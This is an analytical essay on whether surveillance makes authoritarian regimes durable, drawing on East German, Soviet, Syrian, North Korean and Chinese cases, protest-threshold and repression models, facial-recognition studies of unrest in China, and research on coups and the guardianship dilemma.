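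The public dataset still stops at 2010, and its authors last updated it in June 2014, according to QoG's catalogue entry, *Autocratic Regime Data*. A later set, described on the *Autocratic Regime Data Set* page, adds characteristics that change during a regime's life, including how personal the dictator's rule is. Geddes and colleagues recorded who controlled the security forces but not how many informers or cameras those forces had, so anyone studying surveillance has to look at individual countries.

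### East Germany

East Germany had one of the densest networks of secret police and informers ever documented. In 1989 the Ministry for State Security (Stasi) employed about 91,000 people in a country of 16.4 million, or one for every 180 residents. It also had roughly 180,000 informers, so about one person in 60 worked for it in some way. Watching the whole world at that density would take 44 million employees and nearly 90 million informers.

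The Stasi opened letters, tapped telephones and placed informers in opposition groups. In June 1989 it counted about 160 of these groups, with some 2,500 active members. It knew the organised opposition fairly well, but most of the people who marched that autumn did not belong to any group. In August the minister, Erich Mielke, asked regional commanders whether another 17 June was about to break out, meaning the 1953 uprising that Soviet tanks had crushed. One commander answered that it wouldn't, because the Stasi was there to prevent it.

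Hungary opened its border with Austria to East Germans in September 1989, and tens of thousands left. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The authorities had assembled thousands of armed police, soldiers and militiamen. Local party leaders asked Berlin for instructions, received no clear order in time, and held the forces back. Nine days later the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, removed Erich Honecker, who had led the country since 1971.

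On 9 November a party spokesman announced by mistake that new travel rules applied immediately, and crowds gathered at the Berlin Wall. Harald Jäger, the Stasi officer in charge of passport control at the Bornholmer Strasse crossing, telephoned his superiors, got no useful guidance, and opened the gate.

More than 300,000 Soviet soldiers were stationed in East Germany, and this time they stayed in their barracks. Geddes lists East Germany among seven regimes that depended on foreign troops or the threat of foreign intervention. These seven lasted 34 years on average, about ten years longer than other single-party regimes. So some of the durability one might credit to the Stasi probably came from the Soviet army.

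### The Soviet Union

By 1991 the KGB, the Soviet security agency, had close to half a million staff, including more than 200,000 border troops, for a population of about 290 million. That is roughly one for every 600 people, less than a third of the Stasi's density. Even so, the KGB had broken up most organised dissident groups by the early 1980s.

The Soviet regime had earlier survived far greater threats than dissidents. Levitsky and Way write that Stalin withdrew to a country house days after Germany invaded in 1941 and, by one account, seemed to expect arrest when colleagues arrived, but the colleagues left him in charge. Levitsky and Way argue that the civil war after the revolution had given the regime a united leadership and a loyal security apparatus, and had destroyed the organisations that might have replaced it.

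Fifty years later, the Soviet leadership began the changes that ended the regime. Three elderly leaders died between November 1982 and March 1985, and the party then chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who relaxed censorship and allowed competitive elections. Nationalist movements could organise openly, and voters in several republics elected leaders who wanted independence. The KGB could report all this, but Gorbachev had permitted much of it. In August 1991 a group that included the KGB's chairman tried to take power. Crowds surrounded the Russian parliament, the KGB's special forces did not attack it, and the coup failed within three days. The Soviet Union dissolved in December, 74 years after the revolution.

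Kailitz and Stockemer write that mass pressure brought down most communist regimes. This is only partly right for the Soviet Union, where protest on that scale became possible only after the leadership had loosened its control.

### Syria

The Assad family ruled Syria from 1970 with the help of four main intelligence agencies, which watched one another as well as the public. By common estimates, they had 50,000 to 70,000 full-time staff before the civil war, or one for every 290 to 400 of Syria's roughly 20 million people, not counting informers. When mass protests began in 2011, the agencies arrested and tortured huge numbers of people, but the protests grew into a civil war.

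In their 2014 article, Geddes and colleagues described the Assad regime in Syria as "falling as we write". It lasted another ten years, largely because Iran, the Lebanese militia Hezbollah and, from 2015, the Russian air force fought for it. By late 2024 Russia was occupied in Ukraine, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah. Rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked from the north-west on 27 November. They took Aleppo within days, Hama on 5 December and Damascus on 8 December, and Bashar al-Assad fled to Moscow.

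The Syrian rebels had spent years preparing in territory that the government's checkpoints and police could not reach. Inside government territory, the security agencies could punish soldiers for complaining but could not make badly paid conscripts fight. On 4 December 2024, four days before his government fell, Assad ordered a 50% pay rise for career soldiers, but many soldiers had already taken off their uniforms and gone home.

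A government that depends on fear can look secure until shortly before it falls, because people who would welcome that have strong reasons to hide their views. The length of the final crisis is therefore a poor measure of how long the regime had been weak.

### North Korea and China

North Korea's regime dates from 1948. It has survived the Korean War, the loss of Soviet aid, a famine in the 1990s that killed at least several hundred thousand people, and two transfers of power from father to son. Officials grade families by their presumed loyalty, and people need permits to travel. Each neighbourhood unit of some 20 to 40 households has a leader who reports on the residents. Outsiders have no reliable count of the informers.

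Much forbidden activity continues in North Korea despite the surveillance. Many North Koreans have lived by private trade since the famine, and smugglers bring in South Korean films on memory sticks. Police who discover this often take a bribe instead of making an arrest. Enforcement has thus partly lapsed, but the regime remains entrenched. The lapse need not threaten the rulers, because an officer who takes bribes from traders may still report a political plot. It would matter more in a system meant to stop weapons, where one officer taking a bribe from the wrong smuggler could be enough for a disaster.

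Surveillance is only one of several explanations for North Korea's survival. China has continued to supply the country, nuclear weapons now deter an invasion, and most citizens have no legal way to leave. North Korea is not on Levitsky and Way's list of revolutionary regimes, so a regime can evidently last this long without the revolutionary origins they describe.

China's Communist Party has ruled since 1949, for most of that time without digital surveillance. It survived the famine of the Great Leap Forward, the Cultural Revolution and Mao's death with paper files, neighbourhood committees and workplaces that controlled housing and jobs. When protesters occupied Tiananmen Square in 1989, the party's leaders were divided, but they sent in the army, which killed hundreds of people and possibly thousands. Four months later, East German officials faced a large crowd in Leipzig and held their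 forces back. The East German police were at least as well informed about protesters as the Chinese authorities, so better information does not explain why China's government used force and East Germany's did not.

Since 1989, China has installed hundreds of millions of cameras and linked phone and internet accounts to people's real names. The Communist Party has not faced another crisis as dangerous as the one that year. Its 77 years in power therefore include perhaps 20 years of evidence about digital surveillance, from a fairly calm period for the regime.

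### Comparing the endings

*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, attributes the fall of past totalitarian regimes to competition from other states, resistance at home and problems with succession. The five cases broadly fit this list, but in two of the three collapses the rulers' own decisions were just as important.

| Case | Mass protest | Choices of leaders and forces | Foreign support | War | Succession |
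|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Germany, fell 1989–90 | Decisive | Held back from using force | Soviet troops did not intervene | None | Replaced its leader in mid-crisis |
| Soviet Union, fell 1991 | Contributed | Reforms were decisive | Had no patron to lose | Costly war in Afghanistan | Brought a reformer to power |
| Syria, fell 2024 | Began the crisis in 2011 | Many soldiers stopped fighting | Allies too weak to save it | Decisive | Son succeeded father in 2000 |
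| North Korea, still in power | None known on a large scale | Stayed loyal | Lost Soviet aid but kept China's | Survived 1950–53 | Survived two |
| China, still in power | Survived 1989 | Ordered force, and the army obeyed | Broke with Moscow around 1960 | Fought in Korea soon after taking power | Survived Mao's death |

The surviving regimes faced many of the same shocks. North Korea lost its main patron at about the time East Germany did, and China faced larger crowds than Leipzig's. In the three collapses, the security services generally knew who their opponents were, but leaders would not order enough violence, or their subordinates would not carry it out. Surveillance may therefore protect a regime mainly by stopping small groups early, and lose much of its value once rulers need thousands of subordinates to use force. This is a reasonable reading of five cases, but others are possible.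 Syria's army might have collapsed in 2012 if foreign allies had not intervened, regardless of what the secret police did.

### Why the record could mislead

Comparing regimes with and without heavy surveillance can mislead, because governments don't adopt it at random. Suppose surveillance halves the yearly risk of collapse, but only regimes that would otherwise face a 12% risk adopt it, while the others face a 4% risk. Regimes with surveillance would then collapse at a rate of 6% a year and the others at 4%, so surveillance would look harmful even though it halved the risk.

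This problem affects one of the few statistical results in the area. Kailitz and Stockemer found that each step up a five-point scale of political terror was associated with about 36% higher odds of breakdown. They take this to mean that repression is risky because it strengthens the people who could turn on the ruler. The result could equally mean that rulers in trouble become more violent. The scale also measures state violence, which a government with good surveillance may need less of. The analysis omits East Germany for lack of data.

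Long-lived regimes may have large secret police forces partly because they have had decades to hire people, which creates a bias in the other direction. The Stasi grew from a few thousand staff in the early 1950s to 91,000 in 1989, and a regime that fell after five years would not have had time to build a force that size. Levitsky and Way face the same problem with revolutionary regimes, since the early wars that strengthened some of them destroyed others, such as the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia. To avoid counting only the regimes that survived, they searched through 219 autocratic leaders who had held power for less than a year and found just two short-lived revolutionary governments to add. Nobody has made a similar search for surveillance states that collapsed early.

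The five cases also provide too little data to estimate a failure rate precisely. They include three collapses in about 323 years of rule (counting Syria from 1970), or 0.9% a year, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.7%. The estimate also depends on which countries are included. Adding communist Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland, which all had large secret police forces, raises it to 1.4% a year (seven collapses in 491 years).

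Even those ranges are too narrow, because they treat the collapses as independent. By Geddes's dates, East Germany and the four countries just mentioned had a combined 204 years of communist rule by the end of 1988, without a breakdown. A statistician could have concluded with 95% confidence that the yearly risk of breakdown was below 1.5%. All five regimes then fell within about two years. If each had faced an independent risk of 1.5% a year, the chance of all five falling in that time would have been about one in 40 million. They had depended on the same patron, which stopped protecting all of them at once.

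Showing that the yearly risk of collapse was as low as 0.1% would require about 3,000 combined years of rule without a collapse, across regimes that did not share a hidden weakness. The record is far too short to show whether surveillance makes a regime that durable.

The recovery rate is even harder to estimate. East Germany became part of a lasting democracy within a year. Russia was more open for a decade, then returned to autocracy, and in Syria rebels took power by force. One clear recovery in 323 years is 0.3% a year, about a tenth of the rate for ordinary autocracies. With a capture rate of 1% a year, a system that recovered at this rate would be accountable 24% of the time. But a single recovery is consistent with annual rates from almost zero to 1.7%, and other communist countries did better. Geddes and colleagues calculate that 61% of the states that emerged from or outlived the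 collapse of communism became democracies.

All of these regimes also had foreign rivals and relied on large numbers of people to listen, report and guard the borders. 80,000 Hours argues that AI could weaken each of the forces that ended earlier totalitarian regimes, for example by pursuing a dictator's goals after the dictator dies. It still puts the chance of a totalitarian regime lasting indefinitely below 1%, because such a regime would first have to dominate much of the world, though it calls its calculation highly simplified. Every surveillance state so far has depended on people like Jäger, so past failure rates can't confirm or refute this estimate.

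## Whether surveillance prevents mass protest

Police can easily arrest one protester but not 100,000. Someone who dislikes the government therefore has good reason to protest only if many others do, and has to guess whether they will. Economists call this a coordination problem. A widely hated government can last for decades if everyone expects everyone else to stay at home, and surveillance could help keep it in power by sustaining that expectation.

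### How a crowd forms

The economist Timur Kuran developed a well-known model of this problem, and *Now Out of Never* (1991) applies it to the Eastern European revolutions of 1989. The model starts from preference falsification, Kuran's term for hiding one's real political views in public because showing them is risky. But pretending is unpleasant, especially for people who hate the government. The risk of speaking out shrinks as more people do it. A person's threshold is the number of other protesters needed before that risk no longer outweighs the discomfort of pretending.

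In an example close to one of Kuran's, a town has ten residents. One has a threshold of zero and will protest alone. Two will join once two others are protesting, and the rest need three, four, five, six, seven, eight and ten. At first, only the resident with a threshold of zero protests, and the town looks calm. Then a police officer insults one of the residents with a threshold of two, making them angry enough to join a single protester. Two people are now protesting, which is enough for the next resident to join, and so on until nine are in the street.

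| Situation | Thresholds | Number who protest |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 1 |
| One resident gets angrier | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 9 |
| Police then detain the resident who needs four others | 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 4 |
| Police instead detain the resident who needs eight others | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 10 | 8 |
| Police detain nobody, but fear adds one to every threshold except the first | 0, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11 | 1 |

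Detaining one person can stop the cascade, but only if the police choose the right person. Records of who joined earlier protests, and with whom, would help the police choose. Censorship instead keeps residents from learning that anyone is protesting.

Cameras can also raise thresholds by removing the safety of a crowd. If the police can arrest 100 people on the spot, each person in a crowd of 10,000 runs a 1% risk. If software can identify half the crowd from video and the authorities later get those people dismissed from their jobs, the risk is 50% however many turn out. But punishing 5,000 people takes a lot of work, even when the authorities have their names.

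The first and last rows of the table look the same from outside, with one protester and nine people at home. But if food prices rise and every threshold above zero falls by one, the frightened town in the last row jumps from one protester to nine. Nobody can predict this, because residents don't know one another's thresholds and may not know their own. The Stasi's files on organised opponents didn't show how many other people would march in 1989. Software that listened in every home might give a better estimate, but people who knew about it would probably start hiding their real views at home too.

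### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether facial recognition reduces unrest in China. They used 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports. Only about a quarter were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats, such as threats of a boycott. To measure surveillance, they searched 2,997,105 government procurement contracts for purchases from 7,837 facial-recognition firms and found 28,023 contracts with police and other public security bodies.

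Simply comparing places would mislead, as it would with whole regimes, because police buy more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (roughly, a city and its surroundings) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a figure normally varies, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations.

Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people gather but doesn't depend on what the police have bought. They started with 18 weather variables, such as rain, thunder and visibility, and combined them with one another and with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. A statistical procedure then picked the combinations that best predicted local unrest. This gave each prefecture a score for how much its weather in a given quarter favoured unrest. They could then test whether weather that favoured unrest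 led to less of it where the police already had more facial recognition.

Facial recognition weakened the effect of favourable weather on protest, by about a quarter for each extra standard deviation of the technology. Facial recognition and high-resolution cameras together cut it by at least half, while cameras alone made no clear difference. Police forces that bought the software also hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs.

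Beraja and colleagues used a placebo test to check whether prefectures that buy a lot of technology have less unrest simply because they are better run. They looked at facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and state banks. If good local government explained the result, these purchases should also appear to reduce unrest, but they had no significant effect. A prefecture's history of unrest did not explain the result either.

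The placebo test is convincing about hospitals but less convincing about the police, since a force that buys facial recognition may also recruit more informers. The estimate is also imprecise, with the plausible reduction in the basic version ranging from almost nothing to about half. In average weather, prefectures that had acquired more software and cameras combined had more unrest, probably because the police buy equipment where they expect trouble. So the paper is fairly good evidence that facial recognition dampens sudden rises in local unrest, but it does not show that the most heavily monitored places are the calmest.

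Beraja and colleagues warn in a footnote against concluding that China owes its political stability mainly to AI, although they add "(yet)". They also describe how the effect could grow, as police contracts prompted by fear of protest help fund better surveillance technology. In the two years after a firm won its first police contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, it produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. These included better surveillance tools and commercial products that brought in revenue.

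### Dictatorships in general

*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) compares dictatorships around the world from 2001 to 2017. Its index combines experts' ratings of how much each government monitored and censored social media, filtered the internet, shut down social media or the internet, or set up social media of its own. When a dictatorship moved up the index by one unit, a little more than a standard deviation, its chance of facing a protest the following year fell by four to six percentage points. The average chance was 58%, so the effect is modest.

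Frantz and colleagues found that increases in digital repression accompanied more, rather than less, torture and political killing. They argue that monitoring helps governments find the people they most want to silence. In Egypt, for example, the authorities hacked dissidents' phones and then arrested at least 33 opposition figures.

The link to regime survival is much weaker. When Frantz and colleagues compared different regimes, one more unit of digital repression was associated with a yearly risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower, against an average of 3.7%. If real, this effect would cut the risk by about a third, but it was not statistically significant under two other standard methods. When they compared each regime with itself over time, the effect was close to zero and also insignificant. The difference between regimes may partly reflect older strengths, since China and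 North Korea were durable long before they had the internet. But only 41 regimes collapsed in the period, which is too few to rule out a moderate benefit.

Surveillance may also change how rulers treat people who aren't protesting. The political scientist Xu Xu argued in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) that a dictator who can't tell opponents from everyone else has to buy off the whole population with public services. Once surveillance identifies the opponents, the dictator can arrest them instead and spend less on everyone else. Xu tested this using the rollout of the Golden Shield, a Chinese police surveillance project, and found that local governments then spent more on public security, arrested more activists and provided fewer public goods.

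In Kuran's terms, fear of the police raises people's thresholds for protesting, while worse schools and clinics lower them. Protests may stay just as rare, but preventing them depends more on the surveillance continuing to work.

### When both sides get better technology

Phones and social media help protesters as well as the police. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (2021), by the political scientists Tiberiu Dragu and Yonatan Lupu, presents a model in which technology makes it easier for both sides to act. The paper deals with preventive repression, in which a government identifies and neutralises opponents before they organise, rather than with crushing protest already under way.

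The government chooses an effort r, which gives it a chance S(r) of stopping an opposition group before it can mobilise. The opposition chooses an effort p, which gives it a chance G(p) of bringing down the government if it does mobilise. So

chance that the government falls = (1 − S(r)) × G(p).

The government represses more when it expects a more active opposition, but the opposition does less when it expects more repression, because its effort is more likely to be wasted. Better technology therefore always leads to more preventive repression and makes the government more likely to stop the opposition early. This holds even for technology that helps only the opposition, because the government responds to the greater threat.

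Better technology can either raise or lower the chance that the government falls. In a simple version of the model, S(r) = r and G(p) = p, and the costs are r²/2t for the government and p²/2t for the opposition, where a higher t means better technology. If each side chooses its best response to the other, r = t²/(1 + t²) and p = t/(1 + t²).

| Technology, t | Government stops the group early | Group wins if it mobilises | Government falls |
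|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 24% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 40% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 8% |

Better technology at first makes the government more likely to fall, and later makes it safer. The turning point depends on the cost functions, so the numbers don't predict anything about a real country. Between t = 0.5 and t = 1, the groups that manage to mobilise win more often, even though the government has become safer. Someone who studied only visible protest movements would miss those the police had broken up early, and could wrongly conclude that the government had become less safe.

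Dragu and Lupu suggest in *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?*, an article for general readers, that surveillance has prevented mass protest in Egypt. Hosni Mubarak's government was bad at monitoring the internet and fell to mass protests in 2011. Abdel Fattah el-Sisi's government monitors it closely, and no comparable movement arose in the decade after the Arab Spring. Fear of Sisi's army could also explain why none did.

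In the model, the opposition is a single group that the police can find, so it fits Solidarity, the trade union that led the opposition in communist Poland, much better than a crowd of strangers who became angry that morning.

### Why protest in China continues

Researchers associated with the Peace Research Institute Oslo argue that surveillance is less effective than many people assume. In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) point out that recorded dissent in China kept rising while the state expanded its digital controls. They accept that surveillance makes anonymous organising harder and may prevent some protests. But people whose employers haven't paid them, or whose homes the local government wants to demolish, still have the same reasons to protest.

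Their main example is the white paper protests. In November 2022 a fire in Urumqi, a city under Covid restrictions, killed at least ten people, and many Chinese believed the restrictions had trapped the victims. Within days, crowds in several cities and on many campuses held up blank sheets of paper, and some people in Shanghai called on Xi Jinping to step down. The police later traced some participants through their phones. In early December the government dropped most of its Covid rules, though by then the virus was spreading too fast for them to work well.

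Surveillance makes it hard to organise a national movement, but the government's own lockdowns had given people all over the country a common grievance, so protesters in one city could reasonably guess that people in other cities shared it.

The claim that dissent is rising is based on the China Dissent Monitor, a project of the American nonprofit Freedom House. Kevin Slaten, one of Carrozza's co-authors, leads its research. *China Dissent Monitor Issue 11* (2026) records 5,343 dissent events for 2025, up 44% from 3,704 in 2024, but the counts then fell sharply.

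| Quarter | Events recorded | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2024 | 655 | +21% |
| July–September 2025 | 1,392 | +45% |
| October–December 2025 | 1,363 | +8% |
| April–June 2026 | 846 | −45% |
| July–September 2026 | 948 | −33% |

The latest figure comes from 吳 (2026), *中國「異見」遍地開花！美NGO統計*, a Taiwanese news report that also gives a total of 16,845 events since June 2022. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor Issue 12* (2026) attributes much of the fall to censorship. In February 2026, China's internet regulator told social media companies to remove or hide posts that stir up "negative feelings". By a preliminary estimate, Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok) carried 50% fewer posts about protests from March to June than in the year before the campaign.

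This explanation is plausible, but it also weakens the evidence for the earlier rise. If censorship can nearly halve the count while the actual number of protests barely changes, better recording can raise it too. Suppose the monitor found 20% of all protests in 2024 and 29% in 2025. Its count would have grown by 45% even if the number of protests had stayed the same.

The monitor has ways of finding posts that censors try to hide. Global Voices' *Chinese citizens find ways to dissent despite the risks* (2023) describes how the monitor combines news reports and social media searches with machine learning that looks for missed posts on Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. The monitor already used this method in 2023, so its introduction can't explain the rise in 2025, although the software may have improved since. A similar censorship campaign at the start of 2024 may matter more.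 If it made that year's count too low, some of the rise in 2025 came from posts becoming easier to see online again.

The kinds of protest that grew suggest at least part of the rise was real. Protests over unpaid wages in the four months before the 2026 Lunar New Year were up 60% on the year before, while the economy was slowing and more firms were running out of money. Protests over land seizures and forced demolition grew about fivefold between 2023 and 2025, according to 吳. Better software alone would probably have raised the counts more evenly across categories.

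In Freedom House's *Q&A*, Slaten describes the monitor as the only public database of protests in China, so nobody can check its data against another source. China's police ministry counted 87,000 "public order disturbances" in 2005, using a much broader definition, and stopped publishing such figures soon afterwards. The monitor may therefore record only a small part of the protests that take place.

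Even a real increase in protests would be compatible with the results in *AI-tocracy*. If economic trouble raised the number of protests by 80% and surveillance prevented a fifth of them, the total would still rise by 44%. National counts can't show how many protests there would have been without the cameras.

### Two protests under the cameras

In August 2025 a video of students violently bullying a teenage girl in Jiangyou, a city in Sichuan province, spread online. Residents thought the authorities had responded too mildly, and on 4 August hundreds gathered at the government building. The police cracked down, but that evening thousands came out, and some chanted "give us back democracy". Posts about the protest spread faster than censors could delete them, according to a Freedom House newsletter. A second, harsher crackdown followed.

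A similar protest took place in June 2026 in Chongqing, which had more cameras per resident than any other city in a 2019 ranking by the research firm Comparitech. Animal rights activists had found evidence that a local man was adopting cats and dogs to torture and kill them. A crowd gathered outside his building on 8 June, and when police detained some people, more residents came in defiance. The protest lasted until police cleared it on the morning of 11 June.

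Freedom House has recorded at least 30 large protests of this kind since 2024, in which hundreds of people gathered over harm to a person or an animal. These protests are difficult to prevent because they have no organisers to watch beforehand. The first arrests can also make them grow. In Kuran's model, an arrest raises people's thresholds for protesting by frightening them but lowers those thresholds by making them angry. In Jiangyou and Chongqing, anger had the stronger effect for the first few hours or days. The police still regained control in both places within the week, and neither protest grew into a national movement.

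### Fewer protests and longer rule

There is fairly good evidence that surveillance suppresses local protest but only weak evidence that it keeps regimes in power, and the first effect need not lead to the second. Most protests in China concern wages, homes or land, and a national government can usually survive these by sending in police from elsewhere, paying the workers or dismissing a local official. Protest is much more dangerous when it breaks out in many cities at once, because the police can't concentrate their forces. Such outbreaks are rare, so studies of everyday unrest provide little evidence about whether surveillance would help a government during one. In 2022, surveillance didn't stop protest from spreading between Chinese cities, and the government gave way on its zero-Covid policy.

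Rulers would still face other dangers even if surveillance prevented all mass protest. Frantz and colleagues calculate that protests brought down 23% of the dictatorships that fell between 2001 and 2017, up from 16% between 1946 and 2000. About 3.8% of the dictatorships in their sample collapsed each year. At that rate, half would be gone after 18 years. If surveillance had prevented every collapse through protest and changed nothing else, about 2.9% would have collapsed each year, and half would have been gone after 23 years.

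This may understate the benefit to rulers, because elections ended about as many dictatorships as protests did, and many of those elections took place during or after mass protests. Without either kind of ending, about 2.1% of dictatorships would have ended each year. Soldiers are also more likely to abandon a ruler during mass protests, so preventing protests might reduce coups too. But if the other risks stayed the same, a dictatorship that never lost power through protests or elections would still have only about a one-in-eight chance of lasting a century.

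## Coups and defection among the people who run the system

Rulers who keep the public from organising still depend on the people who do that work for them. Guards, generals and intelligence chiefs have weapons, information and access to the ruler, and for most of the period since 1945 they have been more dangerous to autocrats than protesting crowds.

### How often insiders remove rulers

The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Regime insiders removed 205 (68%) of the 303 leaders whose manner of losing power was clear. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

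Svolik counts any forced removal by insiders as a coup, even if no soldiers took part. His count includes Nikita Khrushchev, whose colleagues replaced him with Leonid Brezhnev in 1964. The Soviet regime lasted another 27 years, so these figures measure the danger insiders pose to a ruler, not to the regime. Insiders may also have become less of a threat relative to the public. Frantz and colleagues argue that mass mobilisation is now the most frequent and destabilising threat to dictatorships.

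The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois is the largest register of coups that runs to the present. It lists 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts between 1945 and early 2026, a success rate of 54%, along with 281 conspiracies that never became attempts. The conspiracy count is the least reliable figure, since some plots stay secret and governments sometimes invent others as an excuse for arrests.

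If there were about 150 independent countries on average over those 81 years, they averaged nearly four successful coups per country per century. Rich democracies have far fewer. But a country with one-twentieth of the average risk would still face about a 0.2% chance of a successful coup each year. That is twice the total annual risk a system could face and still have a 90% chance of lasting a century.

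Under the usual definitions, a takeover led by the head of a surveillance service could count as a coup. Powell and Thyne (2011), another widely used dataset, includes plotters from any elite group within the state and counts a coup as successful if they hold power for at least seven days. But soldiers led most of the 474 coups between 1950 and 2020 covered in *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2023). Senior officers were the largest group, and civilians led only a small number. A civilian surveillance service would therefore probably need allies in the army to stage a coup.

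### The guardianship dilemma

In 2023 General Abdourahamane Tchiani, who commanded Niger's presidential guard, overthrew the president and took power. When mutinous soldiers attacked the presidential palace on 29 August 2026, the same guard protected him. Ehigiator (2026), in *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup*, cites a diplomat who said the guard had also retaken an air base with Russian help.

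A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow that ruler, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) models this problem with a ruler and a general. The ruler decides how strong to make the general's force. The general then either stays loyal or attempts a coup, and whoever is in charge afterwards faces an outside threat, such as an invasion or a rebellion.

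Let b be the value of the general's present position, on a scale where being ruler is worth 1 and being dead or in prison is worth 0. Let q be the chance that a coup succeeds, d the chance that the general's force then defeats the outside threat, and c the cost of attempting a coup. Loyalty is worth d × b to the general, and a coup is worth d × q − c. The general therefore attempts a coup if

d × (q − b) > c.

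A stronger force raises both q and d. If the force has strength m, the ruler's own defences have strength 1 and the threat has strength T, then for a general of ordinary competence q = m/(m + 1) and d = m/(m + T). The table uses the illustrative values b = 0.3, c = 0.1, T = 0.5 for a small threat and T = 4 for a large one.

| Strength of the force | Chance a coup succeeds | Chance of defeating a small threat | General's choice if the threat is small | Chance of defeating a large threat | General's choice if the threat is large |
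|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 50% | Loyal | 11% | Loyal |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | Coup | 20% | Loyal |
| 2 | 67% | 80% | Coup | 33% | Coup |

The weakest force is loyal but protects the ruler badly, while the strongest protects the ruler best but attempts a coup in both cases. The middle row illustrates McMahon and Slantchev's main point that a serious threat can keep a general loyal, because there is little to gain from seizing a government that an enemy will probably destroy soon afterwards.

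If the ruler knows how large the threat is, some combination of better pay and tighter limits will always keep the general loyal, though this sometimes weakens the defence. With the middle force and a small threat, for example, raising b from 0.3 to 0.4 is enough. The ruler is in danger when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. A ruler who expects a large threat might build the middle force and feel safe, while the general knows the threat is small and prepares a coup.

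In a preventive surveillance regime, the ruler would know far less than the surveillance service about how many people are plotting, because the service would be almost the only source of that information. Officials in the service who wanted a larger budget would have reason to exaggerate the danger, and a ruler who believed them would make the service stronger than the real threat required.

The prospect of a disaster after the coup would also do little to deter the leaders of a service competent enough to stop nearly every attack, because d would then be close to 1 whoever governed.

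### Refusing to defend the ruler

Guards can also bring down a ruler by failing to defend him. Paine argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that this is the main reason dictators fear competent armies. A competent army often survives a change of regime intact, so its officers have little reason to fight for a ruler who is losing.

The technicians of a surveillance system would have good job prospects under most new governments, which would want people who knew how to run the cameras. After the Soviet Union dissolved, Russia divided the KGB into several agencies and kept much of its staff. The Stasi's officers had worse prospects, and most lost their jobs in 1990, but they did not fight for the regime either. Career prospects therefore only partly explain why security forces abandon a regime. Syria's conscripts, for example, had been badly paid for years when they went home in 2024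 instead of fighting.

Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, attribute the durability of regimes founded in rebellion to power-sharing between the leader and military elites, which gives commanders more reason to stay loyal. Rebel leaders have to trust their commanders during a long war, and that shared history makes later promises to share power believable. A government that set up a surveillance service in peacetime would have no such history with the people who run it.

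### Coups as a coordination problem

A general attempting a coup needs other officers to join, or at least to stay out of the way. Naunihal Singh, a political scientist who interviewed participants in Ghana's coups, argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that most officers try to end up on the winning side, regardless of which side they prefer. They want to avoid a civil war within the army and punishment for backing the loser. The side that convinces everyone it has already won therefore usually wins, often with little fighting.

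Suppose a commander would gain 1 by joining a successful coup, lose 3 by joining a failed one, and gain or lose nothing by staying in barracks. The commander should join only if the chance of success is above 75%. If every commander has these payoffs and believes the chance is 60%, they all stay in barracks and the coup fails. If a broadcast persuades them all that the chance is 80%, they all join, and their joining makes the broadcast's claim true.

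This is why plotters target television and radio stations early. In Niger in 2026, the mutineers blocked access to national television, and the channel went off the air for just over an hour. The government then announced on state television that it was back in control. *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that the rebels were mostly junior officers and frontline soldiers, angered by heavy losses against jihadist groups. Singh found that attempts by the lowest ranks succeed less than a third of the time, while those by the most senior officers succeed about two-thirds of the time. Generals can call meetings and issue orders through normal channels, which makes a coup look official.

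The service in Bostrom's sketch would be far better than a radio station at getting officers to back a coup. It could speak to every officer through the audio link in the tag, cut off the ones it distrusted, and tell each commander that the others had already agreed. Months of recordings would also show it which commanders were likely to waver.

### Agents who neglect the job

Most security officials never attempt a coup, and are more likely to do the job badly or use it to make money. In *Preventive Repression*, Dragu and Przeworski (2018) model a ruler who depends on a security agency to stop opponents from organising. The paper distinguishes two kinds of moral hazard, or ways the agency can put its own interests first. One is "politics", where the agency gains influence at the ruler's expense, for example by demanding a larger share of the benefits of power. The other is "corruption",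 where it makes money in ways that don't directly harm the ruler, such as taking bribes from businesses.

In the model, the ruler is less likely to survive when the agency can choose corruption as well as politics, even though corruption sounds less dangerous to the ruler. Both the ruler and the agency are better off when politics is the agency's only temptation.

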